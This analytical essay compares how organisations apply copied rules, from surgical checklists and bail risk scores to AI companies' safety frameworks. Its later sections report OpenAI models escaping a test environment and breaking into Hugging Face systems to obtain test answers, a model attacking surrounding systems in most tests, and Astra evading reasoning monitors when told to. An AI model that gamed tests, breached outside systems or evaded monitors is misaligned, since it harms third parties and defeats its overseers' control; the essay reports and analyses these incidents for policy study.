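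| | Eight pilot hospitals | 101 Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Change in deaths (95% confidence interval) | 20% to 65% lower | 20% lower to 3% higher |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Change in complications (95% confidence interval) | 26% to 45% lower | 10% lower to 3% higher |

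The intervals for the pilot are approximate and were calculated from its published rates, because Haynes and colleagues gave only P values. The Ontario intervals are for odds ratios, which are almost the same as ratios of rates when events are this rare. The two intervals for deaths barely touch, and those for complications don't overlap.

Atul Gawande, a surgeon who had helped to develop the checklist, objected in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the Ontario study was too small to tell whether a 9% fall in deaths was real. Herigon (2014) at first doubted this because the study covered over 200,000 operations, but then calculated that it had only about a 40% chance of detecting a change. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

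That figure applies to a fall in deaths as small as the one Ontario recorded. If deaths had fallen by 47%, as in the pilot, Ontario's rate would have dropped from 0.71% to about 0.38%, and a study of this size would almost certainly have detected the change. Ontario's hospitals may therefore have gained a modest benefit that the study missed, but not one as large as the pilot's.

The pilot was also small. With fewer than 60 deaths before the checklist and about 30 after, it could detect a statistically significant fall only if deaths dropped by about a third or more. If the checklist really cuts deaths by a fifth, most studies of that size would miss the effect, and any that found it would exaggerate it. The pilot also gives little reason to expect a large fall in a place like Ontario. In its four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could easily have happened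 by chance.

### Ticked boxes

Official figures suggest that surgical teams in Ontario used the checklist, although many critics of the Ontario study thought they had not really done so. In the first half of 2013, almost all of 97 large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations, and the lowest figure was 91.6%. But a nurse in the same operating room often decided whether the team had completed the checklist.

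In an editorial accompanying the study, patient safety specialist Lucian Leape argued that "it is not the act of ticking off a checklist that reduces complications" (quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*). He thought the person responsible for the paperwork would make sure every box was ticked, whatever the surgeons did. Sociologists would call this gap between paperwork and practice decoupling. Gawande points to Britain, where almost all hospitals reported that they had adopted the checklist, but observers found teams following its critical elements in only 9% of cases.

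Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the patients' records. Staff had ticked 89% of the checklist items in the records, but the video showed them completing only 47%. In nine operations the team skipped the last of the checklist's three stages. The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so they will have missed checks that staff made silently. But everyone had consented to the recording, and people who know they are on camera may be more careful than usual.

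So Ontario's reported figures were probably too high, though nobody measured by how much. This makes its death rates hard to interpret, because roughly

fall in deaths = share of teams that really use the checklist × fall when they do.

The Ontario data fit two explanations. The checklist may cut deaths by 47% with a fifth of teams using it properly, or it may cut them by 9% with every team using it properly. Deaths would fall by about 9% in either case.

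Urbach and colleagues complained that few of their critics had considered that the checklist might not work very well. Many of its items, such as marking the surgical site, had been standard practice in North America for years. The pilot's result was larger than the combined known effects of those items, and an earlier estimate suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of deaths after surgery. These are good reasons to doubt that the checklist could halve deaths in Ontario, however carefully teams used it.

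They also warned against counting only the operations in which a team completed the checklist, because teams tend to skip it in emergencies. Suppose a hospital treats 900 routine patients, of whom 0.5% die, and 100 emergency patients, of whom 5% die. Its overall death rate is 0.95%. If teams complete a useless checklist for every routine patient and no emergency patient, the death rate among patients with a completed checklist is 0.5%. Someone who compared this with the old overall rate would conclude that the checklist had nearly halved deaths.

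### Later evidence on the checklist

A trial in Norway came closest to separating the checklist's effect from that of other changes. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, had five surgical specialties at two hospitals start using it in a random order, a few weeks apart. Specialties still waiting to start served as the comparison group. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be chance.

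In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, a debate published in 2019, David Urbach and Justin Dimick objected that the Norwegian result left out operations in which teams had not fully complied. This matters little, because when Haugen and colleagues included those operations, complications still fell by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 8.4 without them. Urbach and Dimick made a stronger objection that the surgeons and ward doctors who recorded complications could tell whether their own department had started using the checklist. However, the researchers hadn't told these doctors which outcomes they were studying.

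Scotland also made the checklist compulsory, but with much more support than Ontario. Local nurses or doctors led its introduction between 2008 and 2010, staff received training, and operating departments displayed charts of how often each theatre used it. *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, by Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, covers 6.8 million hospital admissions with an operation. The death rate had barely changed before 2008. By 2014 it had fallen to 0.46%, about 37% below where the earlier trend would have put it (95% confidence interval 18% to 55%). Patients who did not have operations saw no such improvement, so better hospital care in general is a less likely explanation. But the checklist was part of a wider safety programme that also aimed to prevent infections and blood clots, and the researchers didn't measure how well teams used it.

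Hospitals in South Carolina could choose to join a programme with coaching and team training. Mathias (2017) reports that deaths after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in the 14 hospitals that took part and rose from 3.5% to 3.71% in the other 44. The researchers put the relative difference at 22%. Hospitals that volunteer for such a programme and finish it may have been about to improve anyway. Haynes and Gawande accepted this criticism in the 2019 debate, but replied that even motivated teams need tools.

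These studies suggest that a well-supported checklist reduces complications and probably some deaths, but they don't show that the support causes the improvement. To test that, researchers would have to give all hospitals the checklist and give a randomly chosen half the training and coaching as well.

### Infections in Michigan and England

Doctors often put a tube called a central line into a large vein of a patient in intensive care, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. Peter Pronovost, an intensive care doctor, led a programme in Michigan to prevent this. Staff had to wash their hands, cover the patient with sterile drapes, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible and remove lines that the patient no longer needed. They used a checklist, and nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step.

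In 2006, Pronovost and colleagues reported the results from 103 intensive care units. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of central-line use within 18 months, and the adjusted rate was 66% lower than before the programme (95% confidence interval 50% to 77%). This study also lacked a comparison group. But in 2012, Jill Marsteller and colleagues reported a trial in 45 other American units, which were randomly assigned to start the programme earlier or later. The early starters reduced infections more than the units still waiting.

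In *Explaining Michigan* (2011), Mary Dixon-Woods, a British social scientist, and four colleagues attributed Michigan's success mainly to factors other than the checklist, which many people had credited. Hospitals joined partly because others were joining. Staff from different units met regularly, compared their infection rates and came to see infections as a failure they could prevent, where many had regarded them as an unavoidable part of intensive care. Units were also under pressure because they all had to report their figures. On this account, a hospital that copied only the checklist would be copying one of the less important parts of the programme.

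The explanation is plausible, but Dixon-Woods and colleagues worked it out after the programme had succeeded, and Pronovost was one of them. They could not compare Michigan with a state that had used the same checklist without the meetings and shared figures, so their account can't show how much each part contributed.

England then tried to repeat the programme under the name "Matching Michigan". Julian Bion and colleagues reported in 2013 that nearly all of the country's intensive care units took part, joining in four groups at different times. In adult units, infections fell by 60%, from 3.7 per 1,000 days of central-line use in the first group to 1.48 for all groups combined after 20 months. But infections had already been falling before units received the training and did not fall any faster afterwards, which a simple before-and-after study would not have shown. Infections that patients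 had acquired before they reached intensive care fell in parallel, although the programme did nothing to prevent them.

Bion and colleagues concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider national trend. English hospitals had already had several government campaigns against infection, so many units may have adopted the useful practices before the programme reached them. If so, the English result is weak evidence about whether the Michigan programme works when copied, because there was less left for it to improve.

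Dixon-Woods and another group of colleagues observed some of the English units and found that the programme had transformed practice in only one and made little difference in most. Staff often saw it as one more demand from the government, whereas Michigan's units had regarded the programme as their own. This difference supports the organisational explanation but doesn't rule out the simpler one, that units with few infections saw no urgent reason to change.

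Another weakness of the comparison between the two places is that units did not all look equally hard for infections. Bion and colleagues found wide differences in how often units tested patients' blood. Suppose two units both have 4 infections per 1,000 days. One tests every patient who might be infected and reports 4, while the other tests half of them and reports 2. The second unit looks twice as safe, although both use the same definition of an infection. Organisations can therefore differ in how they apply both the rule and the measure of its success.

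### The same rules in richer and poorer clinics

Carol Heimer, an American sociologist, studied what happens when the same medical rules are used in different countries. Between 2003 and 2007, her team did fieldwork in five HIV clinics in the United States, South Africa, Uganda and Thailand. The clinics treated patients and took part in research, so they had to follow both treatment guidelines and detailed rules on consent, record-keeping and the handling of drugs. The fullest account is Heimer's *Governing the Global Clinic* (2025).

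The rules were presented as universal, but people in rich countries, especially the United States, had written most of them. Poorer clinics often lacked the staff and equipment needed to follow them. Suppose that under a guideline, doctors are supposed to begin treatment when a blood count falls below a set level. A clinic with its own laboratory can do this the same afternoon. A clinic that sends its samples to a distant city may have to choose between treating a very ill patient without the result and waiting for a result that arrives too late. This difference can arise even when the guideline is precise and staff in both clinics understand it perfectly.

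Heimer also found a gap between official research ethics, which staff had to document for outside monitors, and the ethical problems they faced in their daily work. A signed consent form satisfies a monitor but doesn't settle what a clinic owes a patient who joined a study because it was the only way to get good care.

Heimer and Lynn Gazley argued in *Performing Regulation* (2012) that the paperwork was not only for show, unlike the no-smoking signs in Gouldner's gypsum plant. Clinic staff worked hard to prepare for monitors' visits, and doing so sometimes made them more committed to what the rules were meant to protect.

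Five clinics are too few to show how common any of this is. They also differed in wealth, national law and patients, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of each clinic's culture. It better supports the claim that a copied rule can fail because it has unstated requirements, such as a laboratory, a reliable courier or a spare nurse. A new organisation may lack these even if its staff are as committed as those who first used the rule.

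### A risk score for Kentucky's judges

A number is the same in every office, so it might be easier to copy than a medical routine. Kentucky's use of risk scores for people awaiting trial is a test of this. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before the trial and whether they must first put up money as bail. The score sorts defendants into low, moderate and high risk, using facts such as past convictions and missed court dates. A 2011 law required judges to consider it. For defendants at low or moderate risk, the default became release without money bail, but a judge could override this by giving a reason.

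Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Kentucky's law on risk scores changed judges' bail decisions considerably at first, but it only slightly increased the number of people released before trial. Even that increase faded over the following years as judges returned to their old habits. A larger share of defendants missed court dates or were arrested again before trial, so the state didn't manage to release more people without reducing safety, as supporters of risk scores had hoped.

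Kentucky's experience is a cleaner test than the checklist in one respect. Court records contain both the recommendation and the decision, so researchers can check whether judges followed the recommendation. An exaggerated first study is also unlikely to explain the fading, since it happened within one state under one law.

In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that judges in counties with mostly white populations followed the new default more often than judges in counties with larger Black populations. This difference alone can create a racial gap, even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike. In a hypothetical example, 40% of defendants in every county went home without money bail before the law. After it, the figure rises to 70% in a county with 900 white and 100 Black defendants, but only to 50% in a county with 500 of each. Across both counties,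 about 63% of white defendants and 53% of Black defendants now go home without money bail.

Albright found that the same judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention after allowing for different trends between regions. These results may be compatible, because Albright studied the judge's first bail decision, and a defendant ordered to pay bail may still raise the money and be released.

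*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a later paper by Albright, compared cases in which judges received a recommendation with similar cases in which they received none. A lenient recommendation made judges more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright suggests this is because a judge who follows official advice will get less of the blame if the defendant commits a crime. If that is right, a score works partly by changing the judge's incentives, and its effect will depend on how much local judges fear bad publicity, and from whom.

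Giving judges the same risk score narrows their disagreement about how risky a defendant is, but they still weigh that risk against the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted. Making the score binding would have removed this discretion and the judges' chance to correct the score's errors.

### Weak copies and exaggerated originals

People can excuse the failure of almost any rule by saying that it wasn't really used. That explanation is credible only when someone has measured use separately from results, as Møller and colleagues did in Copenhagen and as Kentucky's court records allow. For Ontario, the explanation is still a reasonable guess.

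Poor use of the checklist doesn't seem to be the whole reason Ontario did so much worse than the pilot, because most places that supported the checklist well also saw a smaller fall in deaths than the pilot's 47%. Gawande cites an 18% fall in 74 American veterans' hospitals that gave their teams a day of training, and deaths fell by 22% in South Carolina. Scotland's 37% is closer, but Scottish hospitals introduced other safety measures at the same time.

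Suppose that good support brings a fall of about 20%. The pilot's fall was then 27 percentage points larger than an ordinary well-run programme would produce, and Ontario's was 11 points smaller. On these figures, an exaggerated pilot result explains about 70% of the gap between the two, and weak adoption could explain at most the other 30%. The calculation is rough. Ontario's shortfall may be partly because three months was too short for teams to learn the routine. The 20% may also be too high, because it comes from hospitals that were keen or well supported.

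The organisational view better explains the results in Kentucky, where judges given the same score and the same default made different decisions, and in the English intensive care units, which responded very differently to the same programme. It also fits the Michigan results, though nobody has separated the effect of the written steps there from that of the meetings and shared figures.

Anyone who copies a rule can avoid much of this uncertainty by introducing it in stages, as the Norwegian hospitals did, and choosing at random which departments go first. Results from the departments still waiting then show any trend that was already under way. Observers should also watch how people use the rule from the start, because supporters and critics will have reasons to remember its use differently once the results are known.

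## How AI companies have used the judgment their frameworks leave them

AI companies copied the idea of an "if-then" commitment, in which a company commits to adding certain safeguards or stopping if a model reaches a capability threshold. Each company wrote its own rules, whereas hospitals could copy the surgical checklist word for word.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model is High in biology if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may then release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too.

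Someone has to interpret "meaningful", find out what the model can do, and decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, staff run automated tests and report the results to a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders. The group uses "holistic judgment" as well as test scores to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

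### A law that holds companies to their own words

California has turned such promises into legal duties. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a state law, SB 53, has required large AI companies since January 2026 to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company will prevent catastrophes, defined as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also bans misleading statements about compliance.

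The state largely lets the company decide what its framework contains, and the company may change it later. The fine can reach $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The European Union's code of practice is more demanding on paper, because companies that sign it must give regulators a framework that meets specified criteria.

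A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one company writes that it "will pause" training at a certain threshold, and another that it "may consider pausing". If both reach the threshold and keep training, only the first has broken its framework and risks a fine.

The fine is also small for a large company. If a month's delay would cost 20 million dollars, a company that skipped the pause and paid the maximum fine of 1 million for one violation would still be 19 million better off. Bad publicity might cost it far more than the fine, but only if outsiders can tell that it broke a promise.

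### One commitment, twelve frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed the same commitments. They promised to say at what point a severe risk would become intolerable, and what they would do if a model approached that point. Twelve companies have published frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, compared them.

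Researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they recorded a score, their reasons and the passages they relied on, so that others could check their work.

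Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that many stronger commitments already existed in the industry. The gap between this best-of-peers score and the median was largest for governance, at 75% compared with 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

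Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. It was often unclear who made the final decision or could veto a release. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them.

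Several companies also judge risk relative to their competitors. OpenAI, for example, allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The conditions include announcing the change publicly and staying more protective than the rival. Still, if every company allowed itself to relax its safeguards in response to others, standards could fall a long way without any company leading the decline.

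The spread of scores shows that companies turned one shared text into very different rules, but they did not all start from the same place. OpenAI had published its first framework in December 2023, before the Seoul summit. The companies' products also differ, and a firm that sells less capable models to businesses may reasonably write less about catastrophe than one trying to build the most capable model.

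The scores also measure documents, not conduct. A company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or write a vague one and test its models carefully. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Detailed requirements did not make American nursing home inspectors consistent, which is a reason for caution here. To learn how companies use their discretion, we have to look at particular decisions.

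### The safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex needed

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch the company treated as High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model was the first to reach the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests. OpenAI therefore took precautions against misuse.

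The dispute concerned a different precaution. A table in the Preparedness Framework lists the risks of each capability in one column and the required safeguards in another. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column includes protection against misalignment during "large-scale internal deployment" and sets no further condition. A model is misaligned if it acts against its developers' wishes, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging research.

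The risk column does contain one. There OpenAI wrote that a model able to get round its controls could undermine the company's handling of every other risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, by which it meant the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without the required protection against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the model needed this protection only if it also had long-range autonomy. It had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" in the system card and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote on X that he didn't find the documents ambiguous.

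The critics applied the literal wording of the safeguards column, while OpenAI interpreted it by its purpose, which it found in the adjacent column. If the danger arises only when a model skilled at hacking can also act alone for a long time, then a model without that autonomy doesn't need the safeguard. Lon Fuller used the same reasoning to argue that the dozing passenger shouldn't be fined.

Other parts of the framework don't settle the matter. One row, on long-range autonomy, calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category. OpenAI could argue that everything in that row concerns autonomous models, and a critic could reply that the row doesn't limit the requirement to them.

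However, the framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments such a report might include. The practical difference between the two readings therefore seems to be the burden of proof. The critics' reading required OpenAI to show in a report that the model lacked autonomy, while OpenAI's own reading required a report only if the model turned out to be autonomous.

That would have been hard to show. OpenAI admitted it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as the TerminalBench benchmark. A spokesperson said the model had not demonstrated such autonomy in these tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

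The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the model's steady progress through long cyber exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model still making new discoveries after tens of hours. But the security firm Irregular gave the model multi-stage scenarios that required planning and recovery from setbacks, and it solved none of them. The framework's definition of long-range autonomy is demanding, so OpenAI may well have been right about the model.

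OpenAI handled two uncertainties in opposite ways, which is the weaker part of its position. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it, even though it had no good way to look. OpenAI already had filters and account checks against hackers. It lacked adequate protection against a misaligned model inside the company, and conceded that its monitoring there worked only after the fact and would not have been good enough for a formal safeguards report.

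California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan returned to the dispute in July without reporting any official finding.

Better drafting would have prevented this dispute. If OpenAI had copied the words about autonomy into the safeguards column, or left them out of the table, its commitment would have been clear. So the case fits the view that loose rules cause much of the trouble. But it also fits the economists' point about incomplete contracts, that the outcome depends on who may decide what the text leaves open. OpenAI had to follow the rule and was also the first to interpret it, on the day it released the model.

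### The Critical threshold before Astra

A larger test came that summer. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

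In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to a test. The models were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. For *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) asked outsiders whether the incident met the Critical threshold. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought that on "a plain reading" it did, and Calvin also thought it seemed to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if it didn't, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

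Johnston also noted that the models might not meet one of the two conditions for Critical. The flaws they had used might not count as "all severity levels", because they might not have included the most serious kind. The other condition doesn't mention severity, but it requires a new attack on a well-protected target, and people can also dispute whether this was one. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical, but said it was reviewing the incident and would publish what it learned.

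#### From "cannot rule out" to release

Two weeks later OpenAI itself raised the question about another model, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI was still developing Astra, which had played no part in the breach. The table shows what followed.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position on Astra | What happened to development |
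|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "Cannot rule out" Critical | OpenAI pauses work on Astra that doesn't meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | "May meet" the threshold | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training; its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | No new announcement | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Meets the threshold | Some smaller experimental runs are still on hold |
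| 3 September | Critical, with sufficient safeguards | OpenAI releases Astra |

OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It had promised to halt only until it had *specified* adequate safeguards, and a company can write such a specification itself, perhaps quickly. A strict reader might have expected all work to stop at least until OpenAI had worked out what protection a Critical model needed. On a more permissive reading, work that met the new controls could continue while the rest waited, which is roughly what happened.

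The order of events also fits poorly with the idea that reaching the threshold automatically triggers a halt. OpenAI ended its two-week pause four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the pause followed the Hugging Face breach, when the company needed to secure its training systems. The most visible halt of the summer therefore came more from an accident than from a test result.

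The threshold still seems to have had some effect of its own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the company decided on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it added a requirement to monitor every use of the model with tools, not only training and testing. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company also kept many Astra projects on hold until they met the new security standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) likewise describes the slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

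*OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as "proud that we are erring on the side of caution". That fairly describes the August announcement, since OpenAI acted before it was sure. It is harder to apply to July, when the company had just seen two models break into another firm and wouldn't say whether they were above or below the threshold.

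By September OpenAI had much better evidence. Astra had earned a perfect score on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI then tested it on 20 more recent flaws, and it did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. The company concluded that Astra was Critical.

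OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards were sufficient, which was a different kind of judgment. In tests based on the Hugging Face breach, it gave models very hard tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which monitors rely on to spot trouble. When testers told Astra to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

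OpenAI later added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings. Two careful groups could read all of this and disagree about whether the remaining risk was small enough, because the framework asks for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had criticised the framework for saying so little about the required level of assurance that it "isn't much of a commitment".

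#### Money, staff and a changing text

OpenAI had commercial reasons to release Astra soon. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees sales of AI for defending against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI first offered the model's most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders later. This limits misuse, but it also lets OpenAI start serving the customers it most wants. The company also had a strong incentive to delay, because another incident after the breach could have been disastrous for it.

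According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assesses such risks, while OpenAI insisted that the team remained. If the people who had applied the thresholds to earlier models did move to other departments, OpenAI might have lost some of their shared understanding of the thresholds' wording. Nobody outside the company can tell whether this affected the decisions about Astra.

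OpenAI had also written in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. In August it told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* recounts, but it released Astra first. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" to codify its new training practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, outlines its current approach, which includes closed environments for research, alignment tests before internal use and monitoring after release. As of early December, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

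OpenAI had already changed which document California could enforce. Since May 2026, its framework under SB 53 has been the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI says this document meets the law's baseline, and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices the law doesn't require. The new document has a top tier for cyber risk with almost the same wording as the Critical threshold. But its sections on tiers and safeguards allow development to continue if the remaining risk is acceptable, and they omit the promise to halt development.

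This may simply be a way to separate legal duties from company policy. But it also makes it harder for someone who thought OpenAI should have halted work on Astra to argue that the company broke the law. We would expect this if a law discourages companies from making specific promises, though lawyers could have written the same document simply because they wanted one text for both California and Europe.

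### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic had faced an uncertain threshold a year earlier. Its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required stronger protections, called ASL-3, for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these protections. It said it could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, as it had been able to do for earlier models, though it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed it.

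When Anthropic announced the third version of its policy in early 2026, it said the biological risk from its models fell in a "zone of ambiguity". The models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. The results didn't show that the risk was high either, because a model can pass a written test without being much help to someone in a laboratory. A longer laboratory study gave unclear results, and by the time such studies finish, the company has usually built a better model.

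The precaution had drawbacks for Anthropic, since its filters blocked some legitimate questions and extra security is expensive. But about a week before the release, Anthropic had changed which insiders its ASL-3 security had to guard against, and critics called this a weakening. A company can be cautious in deciding that a threshold applies and still have discretion over what that threshold requires.

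Anthropic was less cautious about another threshold. In February 2026 it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of a junior AI researcher. A finding that it could would have called for much stronger security. The model had done so well on most of the automated tests that they no longer helped to rule out this ability. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, none of whom thought the model could soon replace such a researcher. The staff were well placed to know and may have been right, but they worked for the company that would have had to provide the stronger security if they had said yes.

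OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that the ambiguity is greater for some risks than for others. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a firm answer in 25 days because it could let the model attack real software in a closed environment and see whether it succeeded. Nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test for biology, which would mean letting a novice try to make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. Two companies with identical thresholds might therefore agree quickly about cyberattacks but disagree about biology for years.

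### Comparing the explanations

The companies' texts differ, so none of these cases is a clean test of how two organisations apply the same rule. The closest is biology, where OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold are similarly worded and both concern help for people with only basic training. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology two months later, when it released ChatGPT agent. Both companies acted as a precaution, without definitive evidence that their models had reached the thresholds.

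Julia Black's idea of an interpretive community fits this well. Staff at the two companies read each other's reports, and OpenAI says in its framework that it borrowed the form of its capability and safeguards reports from Anthropic. Since then, OpenAI has cited in its Frontier Governance Framework its past decisions to treat models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Writing down its own precedents is something like what courts do, though OpenAI could drop the practice without asking anyone.

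Incentives better explain the limits of this habit, as the formula from the earlier release example shows. Suppose a company puts the harm at 100 and thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous enough to cause it. Extra filters cost 2, so they are worth adding if that chance is above 2%. Halting development costs 40, so it is worth doing only if the chance is above 40%. At 10%, the company adds the filters and carries on training.

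This looks much like what the companies did. They interpreted uncertainty cautiously when the safeguards were ready and affordable, as with misuse of GPT-5.3-Codex or Claude Opus 4, and less cautiously when the safeguards were missing or very expensive, as with misalignment inside OpenAI or stronger security at Anthropic.

Each decision may have been reasonable on its own, but a company that reasons like this is using its framework as a standard, in Frederick Schauer's sense, even where the framework is written as a rule. The promise to halt at a threshold was meant to hold even when halting would hurt the business. If managers weigh that harm again each time, the promise changes little about what they do.

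Astra is the main evidence against a purely financial explanation, since OpenAI delayed valuable work and said the delay had been very costly. A defender of the incentives view could reply that the Hugging Face breach had made carelessness costly too. That may be true, but if financial incentives can explain both caution and haste, outsiders need an independent measure of the costs to test the explanation, and they don't have one.

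The philosophers' explanation is most useful for the word "halt". OpenAI wrote its 2025 framework when none of its models was near the Critical level, and it seems never to have settled whether a halt covered safety research, small experiments or work under better security. H. L. A. Hart would have called this indeterminacy of aim. The company discovered how much development it was willing to give up only when it had a Critical model. More careful drafters could have dealt with safety research in advance, but they would have been less likely to foresee models breaking into another company during a test. In August, OpenAI itself wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the existing framework.

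Workload is the hardest explanation to assess because companies seldom publish how many hours their reviewers spend on a model, or how often reviewers ask for more time and don't get it. OpenAI did cite more frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated tests it can repeat quickly, and to run slower expert studies only when its advisory group asks for them. Lipsky's overloaded officials similarly sorted cases by whatever they could check quickly.

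Each of these explanations fits some of what happened, and the public record contains only a few decisions, mostly described by the companies that made them. Finding out whether companies read the rules differently or faced different consequences for applying them would require reviewers at two companies to judge the same model against the same threshold, without knowing each other's answer or bearing the consequences.

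## What would make an AI framework dependable

In the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, OpenAI had to follow a rule and also decided what the rule meant. People who want more dependable AI frameworks disagree about how to change this. Some want outsiders with legal powers to check the company's judgment. Others would make the company explain its judgment in public, give its safety staff more authority, or train the rules into the models.

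### Trust but verify

California's SB 53, which holds large AI companies to the frameworks they write, follows an approach its supporters call "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that AI companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check their claims. Lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws.

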